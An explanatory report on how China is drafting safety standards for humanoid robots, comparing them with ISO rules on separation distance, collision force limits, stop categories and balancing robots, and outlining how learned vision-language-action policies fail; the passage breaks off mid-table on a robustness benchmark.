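# How China is writing safety standards for humanoid and general-purpose robots

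## Chinese standards and robots run by learned models

China's safety standards for humanoid robots, many of them still in draft, set out how companies should build, test and operate the machines. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which steers the country's robot industry, issued a draft guideline in August 2026. It defines a humanoid robot as an AI-driven machine with human-like form and abilities that can carry out complex tasks on its own, and calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards on 2 December 2026 in its *Notice Seeking Comments on Nine Mandatory National Standard Projects, Including "Humanoid Robots: Electrical Safety Requirements"* (2026).

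Chinese documents often use the term "embodied intelligence", or embodied AI, for AI that senses and acts through a physical body. Humanoids are its best-known form, but arms on wheels and four-legged machines can use the same kinds of model. Robot safety rules were developed for machines whose movements an engineer had fixed in advance, so they are a poor fit for robots that learned their movements from data and take orders in ordinary language.

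### From a stored program to a learned policy

A conventional industrial robot repeats a program. An engineer leads the arm through a series of positions, or types them in, and the controller stores them with speeds and conditions, such as waiting for a signal from the conveyor before closing the gripper. On every run, the controller computes a path between the stored positions and moves the joints to follow it. If a part is three centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it, unless the engineer has added a camera and a rule for correcting the position. This rigidity is inconvenient in production, but it makes the robot easier to use safely, because people can list its movements, measure their reach and speed, and fence off the area they cover.

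A learned policy replaces the stored program with a mapping from sensor readings to movements that comes out of training on data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = (Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ).

Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction in words, and qₜ for the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint angles. Aₜ is a "chunk", a short run of future actions. The policy π assigns probabilities to possible chunks given what the robot observes. The robot carries out one chunk, then the cycle repeats with new images.

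A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy of this kind that starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text from the web. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of them made by a person operating the robot by remote control. The model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, by Kadam and Parsa's count, and a recent version of Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T was also trained on 20,000 hours of first-person video. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No one can tell how a robot's hand will move by reading those parameters, the way an inspector can by reading a stored program line by line.

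### "Hand me the cup"

Suppose a person in a kitchen says "hand me the cup" to a humanoid. The chain below combines stages from several published systems.

The first stage is a planner, which breaks the request into smaller jobs. *HANDOFF* (2026) describes one for the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 driven joints. It first compares the request with fixed text patterns and uses a large language model only if none matches. For the cup, the list of jobs might be: walk to the table, take hold of the cup, walk to the speaker, hold the cup out. Other systems keep this step inside the policy. The model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) turns a goal such as sorting clothes into short steps in words, for example moving the gripper left toward the clothes, and then turns each step into actions.

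Next, the VLA receives "take hold of the cup" along with the camera image. *DAM-VLA* (2026) shows one way to combine them. One part of the model converts the image into a sequence of tokens, the units that a language model processes, and another part does the same for the sentence. The language model processes the joined sequences, and its output guides the part that predicts movement. The predicted movement therefore depends on both the image and the wording of the request.

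According to *OpenHLM* (2026), GR00T N1.6 outputs 35 numbers for each future step on a G1: 14 for the arms, 14 for the hands, 3 for the waist, 1 for body height and 3 for walking. *HANDOFF* uses 10, which don't specify what most of the joints should do.

A second controller converts the commands into a target for each joint and keeps the robot on its feet. This whole-body controller is usually a learned policy too. Developers train most of them in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score (*Predicting Body-Part Engagement for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, 2026). Motor electronics then move each joint to its target. Some robots skip the whole-body controller for the arm. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026), which puts a VLA on a legged robot with one arm, the VLA outputs six joint positions and a gripper command directly. Each new prediction overwrites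 the last so that errors do not accumulate.

The layers run at different speeds. In the first GR00T model, the vision-language part runs ten times a second and the model outputs actions 120 times a second. Many large VLAs manage only a few cycles a second, and some of them run on a remote computer over a network. The hand can therefore move briefly based on an old image. If a child reaches for the cup in that moment, only a faster layer underneath can stop the arm. No one has written down the path of the hand, and a policy can make mistakes that a stored program could not, such as taking "the cup" to mean a different cup.

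Many robots on sale in China are not yet run by learned models. Yang Pengyue (2026), in a special issue of the newspaper *China Electronics News*, reports that most robots in the industry still recognise an object and then play back a preset action, and may fail when the object is soft or slips a little. Standards written now have to fit both kinds of robot.

### How many robots, and where they work

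In 2025 China had more than 140 makers of complete humanoids, which had released over 330 models and shipped about 17,000 units, according to Guo's *Embodied Intelligence Standards Keep Improving as the Industry Scales Up* (2026). By July 2026 MIIT put the number of models above 400, more than half of the world's total.

The newest count of units is from the research firm Counterpoint: more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, as DIGITIMES's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Pass 16,000 in 3Q26* (2026) reports. Other counts differ widely. For the first half of the year alone:

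- Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 robots worldwide and IDC nearly 25,000. Both figures are in Hu (2026), in *Research Firms Put China's Share of Global Robot Shipments Above 70%*.
- Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, according to Yang Liang (2026), in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Up Nearly 300% in First Half of 2026*.
- Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 sold, according to National Business Daily's *Top Five Humanoid Robot Firms by Revenue Are All Chinese* (2026).
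- A Chinese industry body, the Committee of 100, counted more than 40,000 from China alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, give that figure.

The highest figure is about twice the lowest, and estimates differ even for single companies. Counterpoint counts about 9,700 robots in those six months for AgiBot, the largest maker, while the company gave Hu's newspaper a figure of just over 8,600. Differences over what counts as a humanoid, such as whether to include a two-armed robot on wheels, may explain part of the spread. On any of these counts, shipments run to tens of thousands a year and China leads. IDC gives China 77.9% of shipments and Smart Analytics Global gives Chinese makers over 97%, though the first figure seems to cover robots sold in China and the second robots sold by Chinese companies anywhere. IDC expects more than 750,000 shipments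 worldwide in 2030, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, education, research and training-data collection. About 19% went to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. IDC, which uses somewhat different categories, finds that the share going to research and education, performances and government data-collection centres fell from 83.8% in 2025 to 69%. Some robots do work in factories, however. Yang Liang lists AgiBot robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and a line at the battery maker CATL where Galbot, another Chinese maker, completed acceptance in March. Galbot also works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies.

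Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES. This matters more for safety than the totals do, because a theme park can't train its visitors the way a factory can train its workers and mark out a zone on the floor. Yang Pengyue's newspaper reports that people in the industry expect homes to take longer because of hardware cost, reliability in open settings and the level of safety required.

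### Kinds of standard and their legal force

The legal basis is the Standardization Law, whose current version took effect on 1 January 2018, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 2 lists five kinds of standard and divides the national ones into mandatory and recommended. Mandatory standards "must be implemented", in AppInChina's translation, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones.

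| Kind | Prefix | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding on products and services |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | The market regulator and its standards administration | Voluntary |
| Industry standard | A sector code, such as YD/T for communications | The ministry in charge of the sector | Voluntary |
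| Local standard | DB | Local market regulators | Voluntary |
| Group standard | T/ | Associations and industry alliances | Voluntary; members may agree to follow it |
| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A single company | The company's own commitment |

Chinese law bans making, selling, importing or providing any product or service that fails a mandatory standard, according to China Justice Observer's summary. In *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, the legal scholars Chen and Liu (2024) argue that a mandatory national (GB) standard is not itself a law, because it contains technical requirements rather than rights and duties, and is compulsory only because statutes order people to follow it. This fits the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Administration of Mandatory National Standards* (2020), which require every such standard to have a department that supervises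 it and a law or regulation under which that department can act against violations. The strength of a GB standard for humanoids will therefore depend on how well it is enforced.

Under the same measures, a standard must be mandatory if it sets technical requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet basic needs of economic and social management. This would seem to include a limit on how hard a robot may strike a person, but not a method for scoring how well it folds laundry.

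### From proposal to entry into force

Six bodies recur in the Chinese documents on robots. The State Administration for Market Regulation approves recommended national standards. Its Standardization Administration runs the national standards programme and decides which projects go ahead. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposes and drafts national standards for its industries and issues its own industry standards. TC8, a technical committee that MIIT set up in December 2025, works on standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also covers AI security. The national robot standards committee covers robots in general.

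The lines between the committees are less sharp than the list suggests. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariats of both TC260 and the national subcommittee on AI standards, and one of its engineers is deputy secretary-general of TC8, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.)

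A mandatory national standard goes through these steps:

1. A ministry proposes a project.
2. The Standardization Administration decides whether to open it and issues a plan.
3. The ministry organises the drafting, asks for comments on the text and arranges a technical review.
4. The Standardization Administration notifies other countries and gives the standard its number.
5. The State Council, or a body it authorises, approves and publishes the standard.
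6. The standard enters into force on the date it states.

The nine projects of December 2026 are at the first step. MIIT is taking comments on the proposed projects from 3 to 9 December, and consultation on the full texts comes later. An official of TC8's secretariat told Yang Pengyue in August that preliminary research on several mandatory standards was already under way. If the projects pass, the next document will resemble the notice that the Standardization Administration (2026) sent to ministries about 48 other mandatory projects. The Administration told the ministries to organise drafting, consultation and review, and to keep strictly to the schedule. None of the nine planned standards will be binding until the last step is complete.

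Recommended standards follow much the same route but need no approval from the State Council, and the market regulator issues them in large batches. On 30 July 2026 it approved 323 in its *Announcement Approving 323 Recommended National Standards* (2026). Some projects are cancelled before they become standards, including one to grade the intelligence of embodied-AI systems, according to SESEC's list of national standards projects in that field.

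### How a voluntary standard can bind in practice

Most of the robot standards are voluntary, but a buyer can write a GB/T or industry standard into a tender, and the contract then obliges the supplier to meet it. Public money gives such requirements some influence in China. Local governments, industrial parks and state-owned companies have been pushing the purchase and deployment of humanoids, according to the IDC report that Hu describes. An early candidate for use in tenders is YD/T 6770, an MIIT industry standard on test methods for embodied AI, in force since 1 June 2026. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told Guo that it would help users choose products and check that they suit the job.

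Certification works in a similar way. A laboratory tests a robot against the standard and issues a certificate, and once enough customers or insurers ask for one, a maker without it loses sales. Zhu Jie, a vice-president at AgiBot, told Guo about linking standards, testing, certification and deployment in one loop. Lawmakers can also cite a recommended standard in a regulation, which makes the cited parts compulsory. Chen and Liu's point about outside force then applies to a standard that began as voluntary.

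The last route is through the courts. When a robot has injured someone, a judge may have to decide whether the maker or operator took reasonable care, and can use a published standard as a measure. A maker that ignored the standard will have to explain why, even though no law required compliance. But a standard that only limits battery temperature and gripping force won't help a judge assess an injury caused by a robot misunderstanding an instruction.

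## How ISO standards protect people who work beside robots

The most detailed rules for protecting people who work near robots come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Part 1 of its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, is for the manufacturer. Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that fits a gripper to the robot and builds the workplace around it. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. Part 2 now includes most of the detailed methods for working beside a robot without a fence, which ISO had published in 2016 as a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066.

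### What changed in 2025

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter. The design chapter of Part 1 has about tripled in length, to more than 60 provisions, and much of the new text concerns software and control. A manufacturer must now assess cyber threats and add user authentication and encryption where a threat could endanger people. It must also be able to verify safety settings, such as a speed limit. One way is to use a checksum, a short number computed from the settings that reveals any later change. The checksum covers the limits on the robot's movement but not the program that chooses the movement, so a company could replace a learned policy without changing the checksum.

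Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons (N) and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II and needs more reliable safety functions.

| Matter | 2011 editions | 2025 editions |
|---|---|---|
| What the integrator assesses | The robot system | The robot application |
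| Work without a fence | Four methods in a short list | Detailed requirements, mostly from ISO/TS 15066 |
| Reliability of safety functions | In general PL d, for all robots | PL b for Class I, PL d for Class II |
| Cybersecurity | Nothing | Threat assessment and countermeasures |
| Tasks to consider in the risk assessment | 10 | 22 |
| Force and pressure in a collision | No requirement to measure | Measurement required where the design allows contact |

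The contents of ISO/TS 15066 moved into three annexes of Part 2. Annex L gives the formula for the distance between robot and person and is normative, so a company must follow it to claim conformity. Annex M lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and Annex N describes how to measure a collision. Both are informative, meaning that they are guidance, though Hartmann and colleagues point out that the main text refers to Annex M for the limits and makes the measurements themselves compulsory. The limits are the same as in 2016.

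Both parts apply only to industrial settings. The new Part 1 has a longer list of exclusions than the old one. The list includes service robots that deal with the public and household consumer products.

### Robot, tool, task and place

The 2011 edition of Part 2 defined a "collaborative robot". The 2025 edition drops the term and uses "collaborative" only for applications. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) links this change to a common mistake, in which companies believe that a light arm with rounded edges is safe by design and then take too few precautions.

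Such an arm might pass cardboard boxes to a packer. If the integrator swaps its suction gripper for a blade that opens the boxes, the arm keeps its motors and certificate, but a touch that was harmless can now cut the packer. If someone moves the bench so that the packer stands between the arm and a wall, the arm can crush the packer against the wall. Part 2 therefore defines the application as the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the task program and the supporting machines. The integrator assesses all of these where they are installed, following the general machinery standard ISO 12100, which involves listing the hazards, estimating how severe and how likely the harm is, reducing the risk and checking what remains. The 22 tasks to consider include commissioning, software integration and disposal.

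This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose humanoid because someone has to know the task before the robot starts and reassess the risks when it changes. A shop that buys a humanoid may give it a new task with every instruction, and with it a new workpiece and perhaps a new place. Nobody will carry out a new risk assessment each time, such as when the instruction changes from "fold the shirts" to "bring me the scissors". A maker can instead assess the worst things the robot could plausibly do, but the list is very long for a machine with two hands and legs. For the same reason, a buyer in China or anywhere else can learn only a limited amount from a certificate that covers the robot alone.

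### Keeping a distance

ISO/TS 15066 described four ways of working without a fence. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in its space. In hand guiding, a person leads the arm directly. The other two involve calculation. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force.

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator needs the protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula as

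S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes: the person's speed times the sum of reaction time and stopping time. Without a measurement of the person's speed, the value is 1.6 metres per second (m/s), a walking pace.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, its speed times its reaction time.
- S_s is the distance it covers while braking.
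- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

As an example with invented but ordinary values, let an arm move at 1 m/s, react in 0.1 seconds and brake evenly to a standstill in another 0.3. The person walks 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The arm moves 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m during it. With 0.20 m for C, 0.08 m for Z_d and 0.02 m for Z_r, the distance is

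0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 1.19 m.

More than half of the distance comes from the person's walking. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in half the time and the distance falls to about 0.79 m. The calculation also assumes that people walk. For a child running at 3 m/s, the first arrangement would need about 1.75 m.

Fast electronics can shorten the distance a good deal. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. As the survey notes, this figure leaves out C and Z_d. It also assumes a braking distance of only 5 cm, although an arm that slows at a constant rate from 5 m/s to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 25 cm. Using 25 cm raises the result to about 0.44 m, before any allowance for the sensor.

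In a factory, the sensor is often a laser scanner that sweeps a flat field just above the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. If d is the person's distance from the robot, d₀ the edge of the protective field and d₁ the edge of the warning field, the controller multiplies the normal speed between the two edges by

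s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀).

The robot runs normally beyond the warning field, moves at half speed halfway through it, and stops inside the protective field. A controller can instead compute the highest permissible speed from the measured distance, as in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021).

The calculation is the same whether the robot follows a stored program or a learned policy, as long as a reliable sensor detects the person and a reliable controller enforces the speed. But the robot stops whenever someone comes close, so the method is useless for a robot whose job is to hand people things.

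### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting starts from what the body can bear. ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them, and Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation step by step. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the spring is the soft tissue, with stiffness k. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force F is at its highest. By then the two masses have lost ½μv² of their energy of motion, where

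μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is the reduced mass of robot and person together. A spring under force F stores the energy F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk), or v = F/√(μk) for the highest speed that keeps the force within a limit F.

The specification estimates the robot's mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload (m_R = M/2 + m_L). The force limits are based largely on a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. On the back of the hand, for example, the limit is 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*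 (2022).

Now take a collaborative arm with 16 kg of moving parts that carries 2 kg, so that m_R = 16/2 + 2 = 10 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the specification's constants for 12 parts of the body. The chest has an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre (25,000 N per metre) and a slow-contact limit of 140 N, or 280 N for a brief impact. The reduced mass is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg, and the highest speed is

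v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s.

The same arm has very different limits for other contacts:

| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 8.0 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Cannot move | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |
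| Face, at the slow-contact limit | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 3.1 kg | 0.14 m/s |

A free hand is light and is pushed aside, so the arm may move at more than a metre per second. A trapped hand takes the full impact, so the permitted speed drops by a factor of eight. These values are realistic. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) applied the formula to two real arms that could trap a hand and found limits of 0.13 m/s for one from Universal Robots and 0.16 m/s for one from KUKA. A single speed limit is therefore not equivalent to a force limit. According to the newspaper Beijing Daily, new Chinese standards recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s for humanoids near people. At that speed, the arm in the example would press on a trapped hand with about 430 N, three times the permitted force.

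The method has known weaknesses. All the volunteers were healthy adults, which is reasonable for a factory but less so for a shopping centre. The specification also limits pressure (force divided by contact area), because a corner hurts more than a flat surface at the same force, but the contact area depends on what the robot is holding. Zanella and colleagues also criticise the estimate of the robot's mass. It is too high in most postures, which slows the robot unnecessarily, and too low in some, which makes the permitted speed unsafe. They add that the specification lowers the force limit for a trapped body part, but its collision model still assumes that the body part can move away. They would treat it as immovable, as the table does for the trapped hand.

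Integrators face a further difficulty when they apply the method to a learned policy. They can easily impose a speed limit from outside, but the right limit depends on which part of the body the robot could hit and whether it could trap that part. With a stored program, the integrator can check the path for places where a hand could get caught. A learned policy has no stored path to check, so the cautious choice is to apply the worst-case limit everywhere. For the arm in the example, that limit is 0.14 m/s, which is too slow for most work to be worthwhile.

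### Performance levels and the separate stop

Both methods depend on a working control system. If the laser scanner fails unnoticed, the separation distance protects nobody. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such systems, and ISO 13849-1 grades them by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* describes the level as essentially the risk of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it, even if nobody is hurt.

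PL d means that a safety function has at least one dangerous failure in ten million hours but fewer than one in a million (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour). PL b, the level for Class I robots, allows up to one in 100,000 hours. A million hours is 114 years of continuous running for one machine, but ten thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year each run for a total of 20 million hours a year. At PL d, that could mean between 2 and 20 dangerous failures of each safety function every year. Most would injure nobody, because nobody would be in the way.

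Designers can't observe failures that rare, so they calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the relays, processors and sensors in the circuit. They then allow for duplicate channels, where one takes over if the other fails, and for self-tests that catch a fault before it matters. The 2025 edition of Part 1 requires the manufacturer to report these values for every safety function, along with its response time, so that the integrator can use them in calculations such as the one for separation distance.

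A robot has several safety functions. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. In a protective stop, the controller halts the robot automatically when a scanner detects someone or a gate opens. Other functions monitor the robot's speed or check that a stopped robot stays still. Designers normally keep all of these apart from the task program, on separate or specially checked hardware, because a stop has to work even when the task program is at fault. Integrators also change task programs often, and the failure rate is valid only if the system stays as it was when the engineers analysed it.

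The argument for separation is stronger for learned models, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for a VLA from a parts list. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The American humanoid Digit, from Agility Robotics, has a separate safety controller whose functions meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This kind of layer limits how fast the robot moves and how close it gets to people, whatever the model does, but it doesn't check whether the robot has picked up the right cup.

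### Why a balancing robot breaks the method

The obvious safe state for an industrial arm is at rest with the power off, because its base is bolted to the floor and its brakes hold the joints. The 2025 edition of Part 1 requires the arm to stay in a safe position when the power fails. All the safety functions above ultimately bring the arm to that state.

A two-legged humanoid has no safe state without power while it is standing. It stays upright because its controller corrects its balance many times a second, and without power it falls. Brakes in the joints wouldn't help much, since a robot that freezes in mid-step tips over. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts power at once, category 1 brings the machine to rest and then cuts power, and category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that a category 0 stop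 on a walking humanoid takes away its ability to catch itself or get down under control, so the fall may do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop.

In the chest example, the arm had about 2 joules of energy of motion at its highest permitted speed. A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 60 cm in a fall releases about 180 joules, roughly ninety times as much. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but no soft cover will make up for so large a difference. The formula for separation distance has a similar flaw. It assumes that the robot ends up where its brakes stop it, but a humanoid can fall its own height in any direction after it has stopped.

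Makers have so far relied mainly on category 1. When someone presses Digit's emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped gently without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility's newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. This is sensible because kneeling makes the robot lower and harder to tip over. Some of the industry is further behind. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at a trade fair that humanoids lacked even "that easy big red button", according to Tech Briefs.

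To make a controlled stop, though, a humanoid has to stand still or kneel safely, which takes working motors, sensors and balancing software, any of which may have failed. Its stop button therefore depends on some of the robot's complicated software, unlike the stop button on an arm. If a knee motor fails in mid-step, a category 1 stop may also end in a fall. Balance thus becomes a safety function, and someone has to decide how reliable it must be. The *Wrong Bet* article suggests using the ordinary procedure in ISO 13849-1, which considers how badly the failure could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. A falling robot of more than 30 kg can injure people, so the required performance level will not be low. But most humanoids balance using a learned policy, and it is disputed whether such software can have a performance level at all.

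The humanoid study group of the IEEE, an engineering association, came to a similar view. It named stability as the main safety problem, according to MIT Technology Review, and wants new standards before humanoids work more closely with people. The group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has 26 of its roughly 90 pages on stability.

### ISO 25785-1, the draft for balancing robots

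No ISO safety standard yet fits a walking robot in a warehouse. In 2025, MTA, a British trade association, published the reasoning behind a proposal to fill this gap. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial settings.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to become that standard. The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO's page for it defines as needing active control to stay balanced and being potentially unstable without power. The number of legs, wheels and arms doesn't matter, so a four-legged robot or a humanoid on two self-balancing wheels can fall under it. A humanoid torso on a wide, stable base does not, and ISO is working on a separate standard for that kind of machine, ISO 26058-1, whose stated scope excludes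 balancing robots.

Other limits on the draft's scope matter more for the robots on sale in China. The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. The standard would clearly cover balancing robots in those industries, and might cover those in closed data-collection centres, but it would not cover a robot that guides shoppers or dances in a theme park. It also excludes robots if an operator alone controls their speed and direction of travel. The scope mentions neither learned control nor instructions in ordinary language, though it includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

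The first part of ISO 25785 is still some way from publication. ISO (2025) listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it had reached stage 30.20, at which the committee reviews a committee draft. All ISO members then comment and vote on the text before final approval. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, development started in July 2025 and is due to take three years, which points to publication in mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the working group. Agility, which proposed the standard, also takes part and, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, is contributing to an American technical report on the same subject. A second part of ISO 25785, on integrating the robots into a workplace, will follow separately. Until it does, there will be rules for the balancing robot but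 none for its application, even though ISO 10218 now puts the application first.

### Service robots and ISO 13482

The main standard for robots outside factories is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants that fetch and carry, devices that support a person's movements, and machines that carry people. A humanoid that brings someone a cup at home is closest to a mobile servant.

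ISO is revising its safety standard for personal care robots. The draft, *Robotics – Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to service robots in general, in private and commercial use but not in industry or medicine. It no longer covers robots that carry people. The consultation on the draft closed in November 2024, and a standards catalogue still listed the revision as unpublished in April 2026. Once published, it will fit shops, hotels and homes, where humanoid sales are growing fastest, better than any other ISO standard.

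These places are also harder to make safe. ISO is drafting another standard, ISO 25874, with requirements common to industrial and service robots, and describes service robotics in it as usable by people of "any age or ability". A hotel's guests, for example, can include toddlers and people who walk unsteadily. The pain limits from Mainz do not cover them, and the default walking speed may not either. Research has not focused on this problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology.

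### Chinese versions of the ISO standards

China has adopted the older ISO robot standards, in most cases as word-for-word translations with a Chinese number:

| ISO document | Chinese standard | ISO edition it follows |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | GB 11291.1-2011 | 2006 |
| ISO 10218-2 | GB 11291.2-2013 | 2011 |
| ISO/TS 15066 | GB/T 36008-2018 | 2016 |
| ISO 13482 | GB/T 36530-2018 | 2014 |
| ISO 13849-1 | GB/T 16855.1-2018 | 2015 |
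| ISO 25785-1 | None, as ISO has not finished it | – |

China issued both parts of GB 11291 as mandatory standards, so compulsory safety rules for robots are not new there. The other standards are voluntary. Part 1 of GB 11291 follows the 2006 ISO edition, which ISO revised in 2011 and again in 2025. It is unclear whether Chinese committees have begun to adopt the 2025 editions.

The delay matters less for collision limits than for control and software. A Chinese laboratory that measures collision forces under GB/T 36008-2018 uses the same limits as one that follows Annex M, because ISO did not change them. But these Chinese editions predate the two robot classes, the requirement to assess cyber threats and the shift in focus from the robot to its application, so a tender that cites only these editions will include none of the three.

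Chinese committees have had few international standards for humanoids to translate. Beijing Daily notes that the new national standard on how humanoids make decisions and plan adopts no international text because no comparable standard exists abroad.

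## How learned policies and language instructions fail

The ISO methods limit how fast a robot moves, how close it comes and how hard it presses. A learned policy can go wrong in ways that have little to do with any of these. Six kinds of failure matter most for judging the Chinese documents:

1. Unfamiliar conditions: the lighting, objects or positions differ from those in the training data, and the robot's movements go wrong.
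2. Misread instruction: the robot does something other than what the speaker meant.
3. Harmful instruction obeyed: the words ask for something dangerous, and the robot does it.
4. Hazard not recognised: the instruction sounds harmless, but something in the scene makes it dangerous.
5. Manipulated input or model: someone deliberately alters what the robot sees or hears, or what it has learned.
6. Changed behaviour after an update: a new version of the model does harm where the old one did not.

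One accident can involve several of these categories. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on such failures and explains why they are harder to deal with than a chatbot's. No filter can undo a movement the robot has already made, and a slow safety check can itself cause a collision. Small errors build up over a long series of movements, and many training recordings come from unvetted sources.

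### Unfamiliar conditions

Developers train most VLAs by behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to imitate recordings of a skilled operator. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, ℓ) ].

Here aₜ is the operator's action at time t, o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed so far, ℓ is the instruction, and E is the average over all recordings. The quantity shrinks as the model gives higher probability to what the operator did. It has no term for harm or for situations missing from the recordings. If a small error takes the arm somewhere no operator took it, the next prediction is less reliable, and the arm may drift further.

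*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by testing ten models on altered versions of LIBERO, changing one thing at a time. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which several models succeed more than 90% of the time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the ten models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Objects rearranged or added | Instruction reworded |
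|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
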